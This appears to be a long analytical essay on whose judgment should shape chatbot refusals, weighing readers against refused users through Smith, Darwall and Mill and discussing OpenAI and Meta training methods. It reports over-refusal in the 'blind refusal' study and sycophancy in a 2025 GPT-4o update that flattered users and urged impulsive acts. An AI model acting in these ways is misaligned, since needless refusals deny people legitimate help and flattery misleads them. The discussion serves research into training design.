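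The ball game gives a clearer answer because the observers were estimating the player's feelings, which the player could report. The observers on the other team were wrong about how much it hurt. A reader rating a refusal may make the same mistake about the nurse's feelings and so give them too little weight. But correcting him might not change his verdict, since he could accept that the refusal upset her badly and still think the chatbot should refuse the next person who sends the same message.

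## Whose judgment should decide when an AI refuses?

The nurse and the reader may still disagree after each has learned everything the other knows. A developer can't train a chatbot to both answer and refuse her message, so it has to choose whose judgment to follow. The developer could follow readers, the people the chatbot refused, or those same people once they know how things turned out. It could also decide by reasons, rights and law instead of anyone's reaction. Most of the philosophers who supply arguments for these options were writing about people, and some of their arguments change when a machine does the refusing.

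### Readers, because they have no stake

The case for readers starts from the fact that people exaggerate the importance of whatever is close to them. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), the Scottish philosopher Adam Smith compared this to how an immense landscape seemed, from his desk, no bigger than the window he saw it through. Smith thought that a man who expected to lose his little finger tomorrow wouldn't sleep tonight, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed up China. Yet hardly anyone would sacrifice all those people to save the finger. Smith thought this was because we correct our feelings by imagining how an impartial spectator, someone with no particular connection to either side, would see the situation.

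The delay is close to the nurse, like the little finger in Smith's example, while the stranger who might take an overdose after sending the same words is distant. A reader is about equally far from both, so he can compare them better. He can also apply a rule that Smith thought essential to a peaceful society, that nobody may injure another person for their own benefit, even when the benefit is much greater than the injury. Requesters' ratings can't enforce this rule, because the people who get hurt don't give the ratings.

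The main objection is that the reader doesn't know why the nurse asked. Smith noticed the same problem in onlookers who see a furious man without knowing what provoked him. They can easily picture the danger to the people he is angry with, so they side with them. Likewise, a reader who sees a request for a lethal dose can picture a victim more easily than a hospital ward. He also loses nothing if the refusal was a mistake. Someone equally distant from everybody may care little about any of them, and then refusing is easy because nobody will blame him.

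Those who favor readers' judgment can reply that Smith thought actual onlookers judge us only "in the first instance", and that we can appeal from their verdict to that of an "impartial and well-informed spectator". So a developer should tell readers what the user wanted and what the user lost by being refused, then ask them to judge the refusal.

Scholars disagree about how far this spectator is from an ordinary person. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, holds that a person's responses set the moral standard only when that person meets certain conditions. *Adam Smith's impartial spectator* describes a normal person who has learned which emotional responses are proper for everyone involved. Neither view gives much weight to a stranger's first impression. If the spectator is a normal person who has learned to judge well, a developer could train a panel of ordinary people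 and have them talk through their disagreements. On Ben-Moshe's view, even a well-trained panel has authority only when it knows the relevant facts, which a transcript often leaves out.

### Recipients, because the refusal is aimed at them

Suppose somebody is standing on your foot. You could let him see that you are in pain, which would give him the same reason to act that anyone able to relieve it would have. Or you could demand that he get off. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall (2007) calls the reason your demand gives him second-personal, because it depends on your authority to make the demand and on his being answerable to you. A bystander can also tell him to move, as a representative of the moral community. But you have a special standing because it is your foot. For example, you can demand compensation for an injury, waive it, or forgive him.

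If this applies to refusals, a reader can say that the chatbot acted wrongly, but only the nurse can complain that it wronged *her*. She may also be blamed for the refusal, and people who are blamed ordinarily get a chance to reply. Li and colleagues point out that the reason for a refusal assigns responsibility for it. Inability puts the responsibility on the speaker, a company rule on whoever made the rule, and a moral objection on the person who asked. Most of the refusals in their sample gave an ethical reason.

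Darwall's work also bears on refusals meant to protect the user. In *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, Darwall (2006) imagines parents who urge their middle-aged daughter to eat her broccoli. He thinks they fail to respect her authority to make such choices for herself, even if eating it would be good for her. On this view, a developer couldn't justify protective refusals just by showing that they made users healthier.

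One objection is that someone who wants help with a harmful act will also resent a refusal. Participants in Köbis and colleagues' study, for example, preferred agents that would cheat for them.

Darwall replies that only valid demands count, meaning demands that a person has the authority to make. A blackmailer has no authority to demand help with blackmail, so his anger gives nobody a reason to help him. This answers the objection, but somebody then has to separate valid complaints from invalid ones before a developer can use them, because a thumbs-down from the blackmailer looks the same as one from the nurse.

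A chatbot's refusal also differs from the foot case because the man on your foot is interfering with you, while a chatbot that declines to answer is only failing to help. The nurse can demand that strangers not injure her, but not that every stranger answer her questions. Her claim would be stronger if she paid for a service that promised to answer medical questions, or if she had nowhere else to look. It would also be a claim against the developer rather than the chatbot, since it's doubtful that a chatbot can be answerable to anyone in Darwall's sense.

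Darwall's argument therefore gives more support to affected third parties than to most requesters. If a chatbot tells a requester a lethal dose and he uses it to poison a child, the child suffers far worse harm than having a foot stepped on, and has a complaint that neither the requester nor a reader can make in the same way. A reader can speak up for the child as a representative of the moral community, but can't accept the risk on the child's behalf.

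But refusals can also harm third parties. The nurse's patient may need her to get the figure quickly. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, describe a slower harm. People have long used public forums to share ways around unjust or absurd rules. If they take these questions to chatbots that refuse to answer, the forums will stop growing, and other people will have fewer places to find out what to do.

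### Recipients, once they know how things turned out

A person's first reaction to a refusal may rest on a mistake. The man who was angry with ChatGPT for cutting off their conversation later thought ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. Asking people to judge a refusal later lets them learn something first, and it still respects their authority over their own lives, as the argument for relying on recipients' judgments requires.

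This resembles a common view, held by philosophers such as Peter Railton, that what is good for a person depends on what a fully informed version of that person would want for them as they actually are. No user is fully informed, but someone who answers a month later knows some of what happened. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* similarly describes a parent's restriction on a child as a wager that the child will eventually see that the restriction was wise. A protective refusal could be the same kind of wager, but most chatbot users are adults, and many would object to it for the same reason as the daughter with the broccoli.

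Later judgments are hard to collect, because people leave, forget or die. They can also be less accurate about what the experience was like. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly less cold. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it involved more pain in total.

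Psychologists use such results to distinguish experienced wellbeing, how people feel from moment to moment, from remembered wellbeing. A refusal that wastes ten minutes of the nurse's time but ends warmly might leave a better memory than a blunt one that takes ten seconds. If so, her later rating would be better informed about the consequences but less accurate about how the refusal felt, and a developer would have to decide whether it cared about the consequences or the feeling.

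The AI's answer can also change the standard that a person later uses to judge it. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, discusses a similar worry about asking parents whether to have children. Parents are glad that their children exist, which may make their testimony unreliable, although Harman argues that a woman can still decide rationally by relying on it. The worry is more serious with a chatbot, because it can argue for the standard as well as the decision. Suppose it persuades a man to leave a secure job and also convinces him that only cowards want security. A year later, he may rate its advice highly even if he has run out of money.

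One reply is to trust later judgments only if they don't depend on which response the person got. A follow-up study could test this by refusing people at random and comparing the later judgments of those who were refused with those who weren't. If both groups favoured an answer, the response they got couldn't by itself explain their agreement. If each group favoured whatever it had received, we could learn very little from the later ratings.

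Another reply is to use the opinion the person would reach by thinking carefully, instead of their actual later opinion. *Internal and External Paternalism* describes a view of this kind, on which a person's present judgments can be mistaken only by a standard whose authority she could come to recognise through deliberation. The man who left his job might withdraw his approval if he thought it through. But a developer can't find out what he would conclude just by sending him a questionnaire.

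Later approval may not be necessary. John Stuart Mill thought that a passer-by could justifiably seize someone who was about to cross a bridge he didn't know was unsafe, if there was no time to warn him. *Weak Paternalism*, a discussion of Mill's views, argues that stopping such a person isn't wrong even if he condemns it afterwards. If that is right, his later judgment is at most evidence about whether the passer-by did the right thing.

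### No one's reaction, because reasons should decide

On the fourth view, all reactions are only evidence. The nurse's anger is a sign that she lost something by being refused, but whether the refusal was right depends on what effects the figure would have, what the chatbot's developer owes her and other people, and what the law requires. A refusal could therefore be wrong even if everyone approved of it.

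Pattison and colleagues give a reason to take this view seriously. They use "blind refusal" to mean refusing to help someone break a rule without regard to whether the rule is defensible. To measure it, they had a language model write 1,290 requests for help breaking rules. Some of the rules were fair, and these requests served as a control. In the others, something undermined the rule:

- The authority had no right to make it, as when a city council tries to regulate trade between states.
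- Its content was unjust, as when a housing association charges every household the same for a pool that only the expensive section can use.
- The authority applied it unfairly, for instance by punishing one employee for something that others do openly.
- The person had a compelling reason to make an exception, such as speeding to get a child with an allergic reaction to hospital.

The researchers sent the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, and another language model classified the replies. The models gave concrete, usable help with 24.6% of the requests about undermined rules and 4.2% of those about fair ones, so they distinguished between the two to some extent. In the other 75.4% of replies about undermined rules, they refused outright or offered things like sympathy, general information or legal options.

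Danger only partly explains these refusals. Using an automated check, Pattison and colleagues found that 57.4% of the requests about undermined rules required knowledge that could be dangerous in other situations, such as how to defeat an alarm. The models gave no usable help 59.6% of the time on the remaining requests.

The models often seemed to detect that a rule was questionable. In 57.5% of replies about undermined rules, they discussed whether the rule deserved compliance, but many of these replies still didn't help. The true figure may be lower, because human reviewers found that the language model classifying the replies overcounted such discussion. Making models more permissive isn't enough to solve the problem. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of requests about undermined rules, but also with 33.5% of those about fair ones.

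The study shows that current models often withhold help with breaking a rule even when there is a good case against the rule. But 75.4% is not a rate of over-refusal. The researchers counted a reply as unhelpful if it sent a tenant to a lawyer instead of explaining how to break the rule, and sometimes seeing a lawyer is the better idea. Breaking an unjust rule can also harm other people. And since no real person made the requests, the study can't show whether people facing such rules would have found the legal advice useless.

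The main objection to the fourth view is that somebody still has to judge the reasons. Pattison and colleagues wanted only obvious injustices, so they used a language model as, in effect, Smith's impartial spectator. It decided whether a "politically moderate, impartial person" would immediately agree that each rule was unjust, misapplied or illegitimate.

Their instructions for another check show how difficult such judgments are. In one example, a county banned satellite dishes in the 1990s, when they were huge, and a resident now wants to install a laptop-sized internet receiver. This example fails the check because the county might object to any visible receiver. A very similar example, about a housing association's 1996 rule and a resident with no other way to get online, passes. Appealing to the law doesn't remove the difficulty either, because in some of these cases the law is the unjust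 rule.

Defenders can reply that needing a judge doesn't make the judge's reaction decisive. A mathematician has to check a proof, but her approval doesn't make it valid. Other people can also examine a judge's reasons, while a bare rating, such as 5 out of 7, gives them no claim to check. If a reader says that the nurse's figure would help poisoners, for example, someone can point out that it is printed in a reference book.

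This reply seems right about what makes a refusal justified, but it doesn't tell a developer whom to ask. The other three views have much the same problem once their defenders have answered the objections. They replace what readers and recipients actually feel with what a well-informed spectator would think, which demands are valid, or what a person would conclude after careful deliberation. A developer can't apply these standards just by adding a thumbs-up button. It can collect evidence about what they require, but whose judgment provides the best evidence depends on the question.

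### Three requests

The four views conflict over only some requests. The table gives the verdict each view would probably lead to in three cases: the nurse, whose harmless request looks dangerous; a man who asks how to hide a tracking device in his ex-partner's car; and an experienced climber who wants help planning a legal but very risky solo climb. These verdicts are inferences from the arguments, since no study has tested them.

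| Who or what decides | Nurse | Man with the tracker | Climber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Depends on who they think sends such messages | Refuse | Divided |
| Recipients at the time | Answer | Answer, if every demand counts; refuse, if only valid ones do | Answer |
| Recipients later | Senders may disagree | Unpredictable | Depends on who survives to be asked |
| Reasons, rights and law | Depends on the risk to other senders | Refuse | Answer with a warning, if people have a right to take such risks |

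Most of the dispute over the nurse's question is about facts: what share of the people who send it are at risk, how easily they could find the figure elsewhere, and whether a refusal would lead them to get help. A shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods, an example OpenAI has used, is an easier case because thieves would learn little from the answer. If everyone agreed that people at risk would also learn little from the answer to the nurse's question, they would probably all want the chatbot to give it.

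Collecting ratings later wouldn't remove the need to weigh one sender against another. The nurse might still be annoyed a month later, while someone who had been in despair might be grateful for the same refusal. People also disagree about values. Refusing the nurse disadvantages an honest person because of what strangers might do, and some people will think this unfair even if the refusal prevents more harm than it causes.

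The man with the tracker and the reader may agree on all the facts, including that he wants to follow a woman who doesn't want him to. They disagree about whether his wish gives anyone a reason to help. Smith's rule against injuring others and Darwall's requirement that demands be valid both imply that it doesn't. A year later he may be ashamed of having asked, or still angry that he couldn't find her, but neither feeling affects whether the chatbot should have helped him.

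The woman has the strongest claim, and a refusal policy should protect her even though she will never rate the conversation. The scheme that Slavkovik and colleagues propose for autonomous machines might not protect her. Under that scheme, users can't override a refusal that protects bystanders from danger, but they can override one based on ethics or law after a dialogue if they accept liability. The man might therefore get his way if the developer classed hidden tracking as unethical or illegal instead of unsafe. The woman hasn't consented under either label, so a better test would be whether anyone other than the user would bear the harm.

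**The climber.** Dworkin starts from Mill's principle that people may interfere with someone's liberty only to protect others. If refusing to help counts as interference, the chatbot should help the climber. Slavkovik and colleagues mostly agree, since their scheme lets users override refusals that protect only the user. But they also say that a blind person shouldn't be able to order a robot guide dog into the road when a driver is running a red light, even though this refusal protects the user too.

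The difference may be that the blind person doesn't know about the car, just as the man on Mill's bridge doesn't know the bridge is unsafe. A guide dog may have no time to explain, but a chatbot nearly always has time to tell the climber about the avalanche risk. So his ignorance would rarely be a good reason to refuse him, unless his judgment were so impaired that a warning couldn't help.

If the climber understands the warning and still wants to go, the remaining dispute is mostly about values. The reader who would refuse gives more weight to the climber's survival, and the climber gives more weight to his right to choose. Ratings collected afterward are especially misleading here. If 5 in every 100 such climbers died and the rest were delighted, every rating the developer received would be positive.

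Few risks fall entirely on one person, however. The climber may have children, and a rescue team may have to search for him in a storm. How much danger he creates for the rescuers is a question of fact that a developer could investigate, just as it could investigate who sends the nurse's question. But even if the developer knew the exact risk to the rescuers, it still wouldn't know whether that risk gives them a say in what the chatbot tells him.

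## How can the two kinds of judgment be combined in training?

Developers already combine the two kinds of judgment, but rarely give them equal weight. In the methods that OpenAI and Meta have published, most of the training signal comes from written rules and from people or models reading transcripts, and less comes from users' own reactions. The users affected by mistaken refusals therefore have little influence over how often they happen. Giving these users more votes doesn't automatically fix this, because opposite preferences cancel out in a pooled score and only some users vote.

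### When OpenAI added users' thumbs

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the ratings contributed.

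Recipients' judgments influenced the training. They also influenced the decision to launch, because the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between the users' ratings and the testers' doubts, and it followed the users' ratings. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such doubts block a launch even when user tests look good.

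The testers had talked to the model themselves, so they weren't readers in this report's sense. They differed from ordinary users because they knew the Model Spec well and were looking for problems. The users' ratings were also immediate. OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. So the episode is better evidence against relying on first reactions than against listening to users at all.

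### Safe completions

A few months later, OpenAI described how it had trained GPT-5 to handle risky requests. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier training had made models depend too much on how a request sounded. OpenAI's o3 model gave full details of the current and battery needed to ignite a firework material when the question sounded technical, but flatly refused a blunter request for the same figures. A safe completion gives general guidance and leaves out the dangerous detail, so it resembles partial compliance.

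In the last stage of training, two reward models each give a response a score between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s). The reward is their product:

r = h × s

A seriously unsafe response gets s = 0 and therefore no reward, however helpful it is. A refusal can get a fairly high reward if it is well explained and offers useful alternatives, which Yuan and colleagues count as indirect helpfulness. The safety score reflects OpenAI's written policy. The judges at this stage are both AI models, and they read only the prompt and the final answer.

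Human readers first took part at the evaluation stage, where they compared two models' responses to 2,000 prompts from real ChatGPT users. The models differed only in their safety training. The readers hadn't written the prompts and didn't see OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

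In one published example, GPT-5 declines to give the firework figures, says why, and offers to draft a list of specifications to request from the supplier. It openly complies only in part, and Zheng and colleagues didn't test this kind of response in their role-playing experiment. The reviewers' preferences suggest that readers like such answers, but a licensed pyrotechnician who needed the figures that night might not.

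### Public input and written rules

OpenAI also consulted the public for *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts that the company had prepared, and ranked four possible responses to each prompt. A language model then ranked the same responses by applying the company's rules, the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

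Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers accepted some of them. The participants were readers who influenced the written rules instead of scoring the model's responses in training. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from human preferences, which may have raised the agreement. It also says that participants judged each case without weighing one principle against another. This is a serious gap for refusals, because someone ranking four replies to a question about a lethal dose needn't consider who else sends that question.

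OpenAI's current Model Spec, dated October 2026, is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) adds that OpenAI has dropped most of its detailed style guidance so that the model's style can adapt to what people prefer.

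The new Spec also distinguishes first reactions from later ones. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also one that decides for itself what a person really wants. The model should consider how users might respond if they had more information or more time to think. For example, it can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat this prediction as the user's decision. This approach takes account of a recipient's later judgment without waiting for it, but the model may predict that judgment wrongly. It helps less with the nurse, since she could reflect for a month without learning who else had sent the same message.

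Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, they will help least with the refusals that readers and recipients disagree about.

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a similar document, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants its model to have. Anthropic calls it a crucial part of training. Both companies therefore use their own written judgments in training. OpenAI also uses staff judgment in testing. Its Alignment Blog describes a test in which a language model grades whether responses comply with the Spec, using prompts that at least one researcher has reviewed. Users and the public contribute mainly when OpenAI revises the rules. Constantin reports that OpenAI is asking people where they disagree with the new Spec and admits that its models don't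 yet fully follow it.

### Training on live reactions

Meta has gone further in training on what users do. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which responses from the Meta AI chatbot would get a "Love" reaction from users. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, but a tenth of the million messages used to train the reward model had.

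The reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. Han and colleagues tried filtering out the examples responsible, but this made little difference, so they kept the data and relied on a separate safety reward model to counteract the bias. Both the safety model and a third reward model, which scored helpfulness, learned from expert annotators' judgments.

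The researchers gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for Love. In a test with live users, a Love weight of 0.1 produced 9.7% more Love reactions than a weight of 0, but helpfulness scores fell by about 4%. A weight of 0.3 produced 28% more Love reactions, and helpfulness scores fell by about 16%. Safety scores also fell. With the higher weight, the chatbot began saying goodbye unprompted, and it kept wishing one user a fantastic day while the user typed gibberish. This happened because users often send a heart at the end of a conversation.

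This training data records only whether a message received a Love. A user who accepted a refusal as reasonable and a user who was angry about it both count as "no Love", so the data is of little use for telling good refusals from bad ones.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious approach, which Meta used for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators. Some read other people's conversations and others chatted with the characters, and Meta regularly asked them whether a response was a false refusal. Users' behaviour had a smaller role. Models predicted whether a user would give a thumbs up or send another message within ten minutes, and the researchers ended up using these predictions only to help select training examples. They found signals from live users noisy even after a lot of filtering.

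A training signal based on whether users send another message would probably penalize most refusals, since Kireyev found that refusals make some users less likely to do so. But it would reward a refusal that annoyed the user into trying again.

### What happens when the votes are mixed

Suppose a developer pools readers' and recipients' choices about the nurse's message. All figures in this example and the next are invented. As in the first section, 70% of readers and 30% of recipients prefer a refusal to a full answer, so an equal mixture splits 50–50. The reward model learns to score the two options equally, as it would if everyone had chosen at random, even though most readers prefer the refusal and most recipients prefer the full answer.

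Training then doesn't push the chatbot in either direction, so its behavior stays the same or comes to depend on an irrelevant feature such as length.

If readers get 80% of the weight, the share preferring refusal is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62, and the score difference is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. Training then pushes the chatbot towards refusal less strongly than the 0.85 from readers alone would. But the difference is still positive, so the push is towards refusing every time, even if the developer hopes the chatbot will sometimes side with recipients.

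A small change in the weight can therefore move a chatbot from almost never refusing to almost always refusing. With 55% of the weight on readers, the score difference is 0.08, and with 45% it is −0.08. Suppose a chatbot starts out refusing half the time and is trained with the drift penalty of 0.02 that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. If training reached the exact optimum, the chatbot would refuse about 98% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second. No choice of weight produces a compromise that both groups might accept. That would require a third response, such as openly partial compliance, which the judges can choose only if the developer includes it among the options.

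### Who clicks and who stays

The calculation above assumes that the developer hears from all recipients. Suppose the chatbot refuses 1,000 people, of whom 300 think the refusal was right and 700 would have preferred an answer. If 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied ones click a rating button, the developer receives 3 votes for refusing and 35 against.

Now suppose the developer surveys everyone still using the chatbot a week later. If 10% of the satisfied users and 80% of the dissatisfied ones have left, 270 of the remaining users favour refusing and 140 don't. The table shows the resulting score differences if each person's approval counts as a vote for refusing.

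| Recipients counted | Prefer refusing | Recipients alone | Equal mixture with readers | 80% readers, 20% recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 30% | −0.85 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Those who click | 8% | −2.46 | −0.45 | 0.31 |
| Those who stay | 66% | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

If the developer gives readers' and recipients' judgments equal weight, the chatbot learns to answer when the developer uses clicks and to refuse when it surveys the people who stayed, even though the 1,000 users and their opinions are the same in both cases. Giving readers most of the weight makes the result more stable, but only because recipients' judgments then count for less.

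A developer that knew the click rates could correct for them by counting each satisfied click 100 times and each dissatisfied click 20 times, which recovers the original 300 and 700. But click rates depend on the opinions the developer is trying to learn, so it can't work them out from the clicks. It would have to ask a random sample of users and follow up until nearly all of them replied, including those who had left. A few hundred such answers would measure users' opinions more accurately than a million clicks.

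### Keeping the signals apart

Instead of pooling the judgments, a developer can train a separate reward model for each group. For the nurse's message, the readers' model would score refusing 0.85 higher than answering, and the recipients' model would do the reverse. With equal weights, these differences still add up to zero, but the developer can now see that the groups disagree and have someone study such messages more closely. The developer can also vary the weights by type of request, for instance by giving the recipients' model more weight when a refusal protects only the user.

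Han and colleagues gave each reward model its own set of prompts. If a message like the nurse's had appeared among the ordinary prompts used for Love, only the Love model would have scored the replies. The safety model could have affected them only through what the chatbot had learned from other prompts. A developer that wants the safety model to limit the influence of user feedback on replies to a message should have both models score those replies.

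Another option is to set fixed limits and let user feedback count only inside them. Safe-completion training comes close to this by multiplying the scores for helpfulness and safety. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while a partial answer scores 0.5 and 1. A sum that weights helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 gives the full answer 0.70 and the partial one 0.65, so the user's satisfaction outweighs the danger. Multiplying the scores gives 0 and 0.5, so the partial answer ranks higher.

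In the method described by Yuan and colleagues, a reward model supplies the helpfulness score, but recipients' ratings could supply it instead. Their dislike of being refused would then influence which safe response the chatbot gave, but training would still not reward unsafe responses.

The limit is only as firm as the safety score, though. Yuan and colleagues allow intermediate scores for borderline violations. If the safety model gives the lethal dose 0.6 because the figure is in reference books, the full answer earns 0.6 and scores higher than the partial one. A strict cut-off would prevent this, but if the developer sets it in the wrong place, ratings can't reveal the mistake because they count only inside the cut-off. Recipients therefore also need a way to object to the limits themselves, most naturally when the company revises its rules. OpenAI now takes public input at that stage,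 but its 2025 exercise asked people to rank prepared examples rather than report refusals of their own.

### Telling readers why the user asked

Readers might make better judges if they knew each user's purpose, but training on these judgments can go badly wrong. In the earlier invented example, an answer gives an honest asker 1 point of benefit and does 40 points of harm when the asker is at risk. Suppose 3% of askers are at risk, and a developer shows readers 100 conversations, each with the user's purpose attached. In 97 of them, the readers sensibly say the chatbot should have answered.

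The chatbot sees only the message, so the reward model learns from a 97-to-3 vote for answering, which produces a score difference of about 3.5. Yet answering everyone does more harm than good (0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 40 = −0.23), because each bad case does 40 times as much harm as a good case does good. Each reader judged their own case correctly, but counting votes gives every case equal weight.

Readers whose judgments train the policy should see the whole range of purposes and how common each is, because the policy will apply to everyone who sends the message. Individual purposes are more useful for checking the policy afterwards, because they show how many honest people it refused. They can also be used in training when the user has stated the purpose in the conversation, since the chatbot then has the same information as the reader, even if neither can check it.

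### Waiting for a second rating

Delayed ratings would correct some first reactions, and after the GPT-4o episode OpenAI said it wanted to use longer-term satisfaction. Retention, meaning whether people keep using the chatbot, can be measured without asking users for ratings, but it may be a misleading substitute. People may return to a chatbot because it flatters them, and someone who got a good answer may have no reason to come back. Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because they predicted retention. When the share of messages that a new user loved on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher.

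Han and colleagues also warn that very long-term signals are much harder to predict from individual responses. A month of other conversations comes between a refusal and a decision to cancel a subscription. For refusals, a small follow-up survey about one conversation would be easier to interpret. It could show where immediate ratings are misleading, even if it produced too little data to train on directly.

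### Should readers decide whether and recipients decide how?

One attractive proposal is to have readers decide whether the chatbot refuses, because they can weigh the nurse's interests against those of strangers. Recipients would decide how it refuses, because they are the ones who feel accused. Researchers are already trying to separate these two decisions technically. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to make refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests are refused.

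The proposal works well for wording in the narrow sense, since a reproachful refusal protects other people no better than a neutral one.

It works less well for partial compliance, because deciding how much to reveal involves both whether to refuse and how to do it. If recipients controlled the amount, their judgments could gradually move responses from general advice about overdoses to the figure itself, without changing the readers' decision to refuse. Readers therefore have to decide how much information to give as well.

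Recipients might also favour vague answers that hide what they leave out, as the role-players in Zheng and colleagues' experiment did. A developer would need a rule that the chatbot must say when it is withholding something, and recipients' ratings shouldn't be able to override that rule.

It is also hard to collect ratings that are only about wording. A thumbs-down on a politely worded refusal may just mean that the nurse wanted the figure. The developer could avoid this by having recipients compare only refusals of the same request that withhold the same information. Even then, a reward model might learn that wordings closer to an answer score better, and so favour answers in general. Meta's failure to filter the bias against refusals out of its Love data suggests that such a bias is easier to prevent than to fix later.

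Readers also shouldn't decide alone, because they seldom know what harm a refusal did. Recipients can provide that evidence even if they don't get a vote. The nurse, for example, could report whether she found the figure elsewhere, how long it took, and what happened in the meantime. When a refusal protects only the user, as with the climber, the main reason for preferring readers' judgments no longer applies, so recipients should have much more say in whether the chatbot refuses.

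With these changes, the division seems a better starting point than any single mixture of votes. But no study has trained a model this way and asked real recipients what they thought of it.

### An experiment that would measure both gaps

To weight the two kinds of judgment sensibly, developers need to know how much readers and recipients differ, and why. The following experiment would extend the follow-up study suggested earlier by adding people who judge the same conversations without having taken part in them.

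Participants bring a request they want answered, and first write down why they are asking and how much it matters to them. A chatbot is randomly assigned to refuse, partly help or fully help. Participants rate the response at once and again a week later. Three other groups rate the same transcripts. One group of readers sees only the conversation, and another also sees the stated purpose. Role-players see both and imagine that the request was theirs. The researchers match the four groups on age, occupation and experience with chatbots.

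Suppose the refusals get these average ratings out of 7, which are again invented:

| Who rates the refusal | Average |
|---|---|
| Recipients, at once | 2.0 |
| Role-players | 3.5 |
| Readers who know the purpose | 4.2 |
| Readers who don't | 5.0 |

Recipients and role-players both treat the request as their own, but only recipients lived through the refusal, so the 1.5-point difference between them is the exposure gap. Role-players and readers who know the purpose have the same text and differ only in whose request they take it to be, so the 0.7-point difference between them is the role gap. The remaining 0.8 points of the three-point gap between recipients and ordinary readers are due to missing information, measured as the difference between the two groups of readers.

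The split isn't perfect, because role-players make a request that isn't their own, so some of the effect of having a personal stake in the request is counted in the exposure gap. The researchers could check this by pairing some recipients with a stranger who knows the purpose of the request and watches the exchange live, like the nurse's colleague. The observers should be strangers because friends might side with each other. The difference between the recipients' and observers' judgments would give a second estimate of the role gap, this time among people who all saw the exchange live.

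The researchers should also compare how far readers and recipients each rate refusals below full answers, because only those differences would affect a reward model. They should ask about the decision to refuse and the wording separately, so they can test the proposal to use readers' ratings for the decision and recipients' ratings for the wording.

To measure the effect of time, the researchers would compare each recipient's two ratings. Some readers should also rate their transcripts again after a week, to show how much ratings drift when nothing has happened. Dropout is a bigger worry. If 15% of recipients never give a second rating, their missing scores could lie anywhere from 1 to 7, which leaves the true average uncertain by up to 0.9 points. The researchers should therefore pay people for the second rating whether or not they still use the chatbot.

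If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the study would need about 200 people in each group to detect a half-point difference between two groups 80% of the time. Comparing three kinds of response would then take about 600 recipients, plus the people who judge their transcripts.

For ethical reasons, the researchers must use requests that are safe to answer and would cause only inconvenience if refused. They can't refuse someone who is in crisis, has an urgent medical question or faces a legal deadline. They also can't fully help with anything that might hurt other people, because random assignment would then decide whether the harm became possible. Some of the permitted requests should look suspicious, such as how to open a locked filing cabinet when the key is lost. Participants would have to agree in advance that the chatbot might not help them, which may make a refusal less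 surprising than in ordinary use.

Raters should also be able to get the full answer whenever they ask for it. Giving everyone the answer right after the first rating would be kinder, but the second rating would then describe a refusal that had no consequences for the rater. A button that reveals the answer is a reasonable compromise, and the time raters take to press it would show how much they minded waiting.

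The nurse's own request fails both tests, because her patient can't wait and the same answer could kill someone else. For requests like hers, researchers would have to use a staged task with a simulated patient, as suggested earlier.
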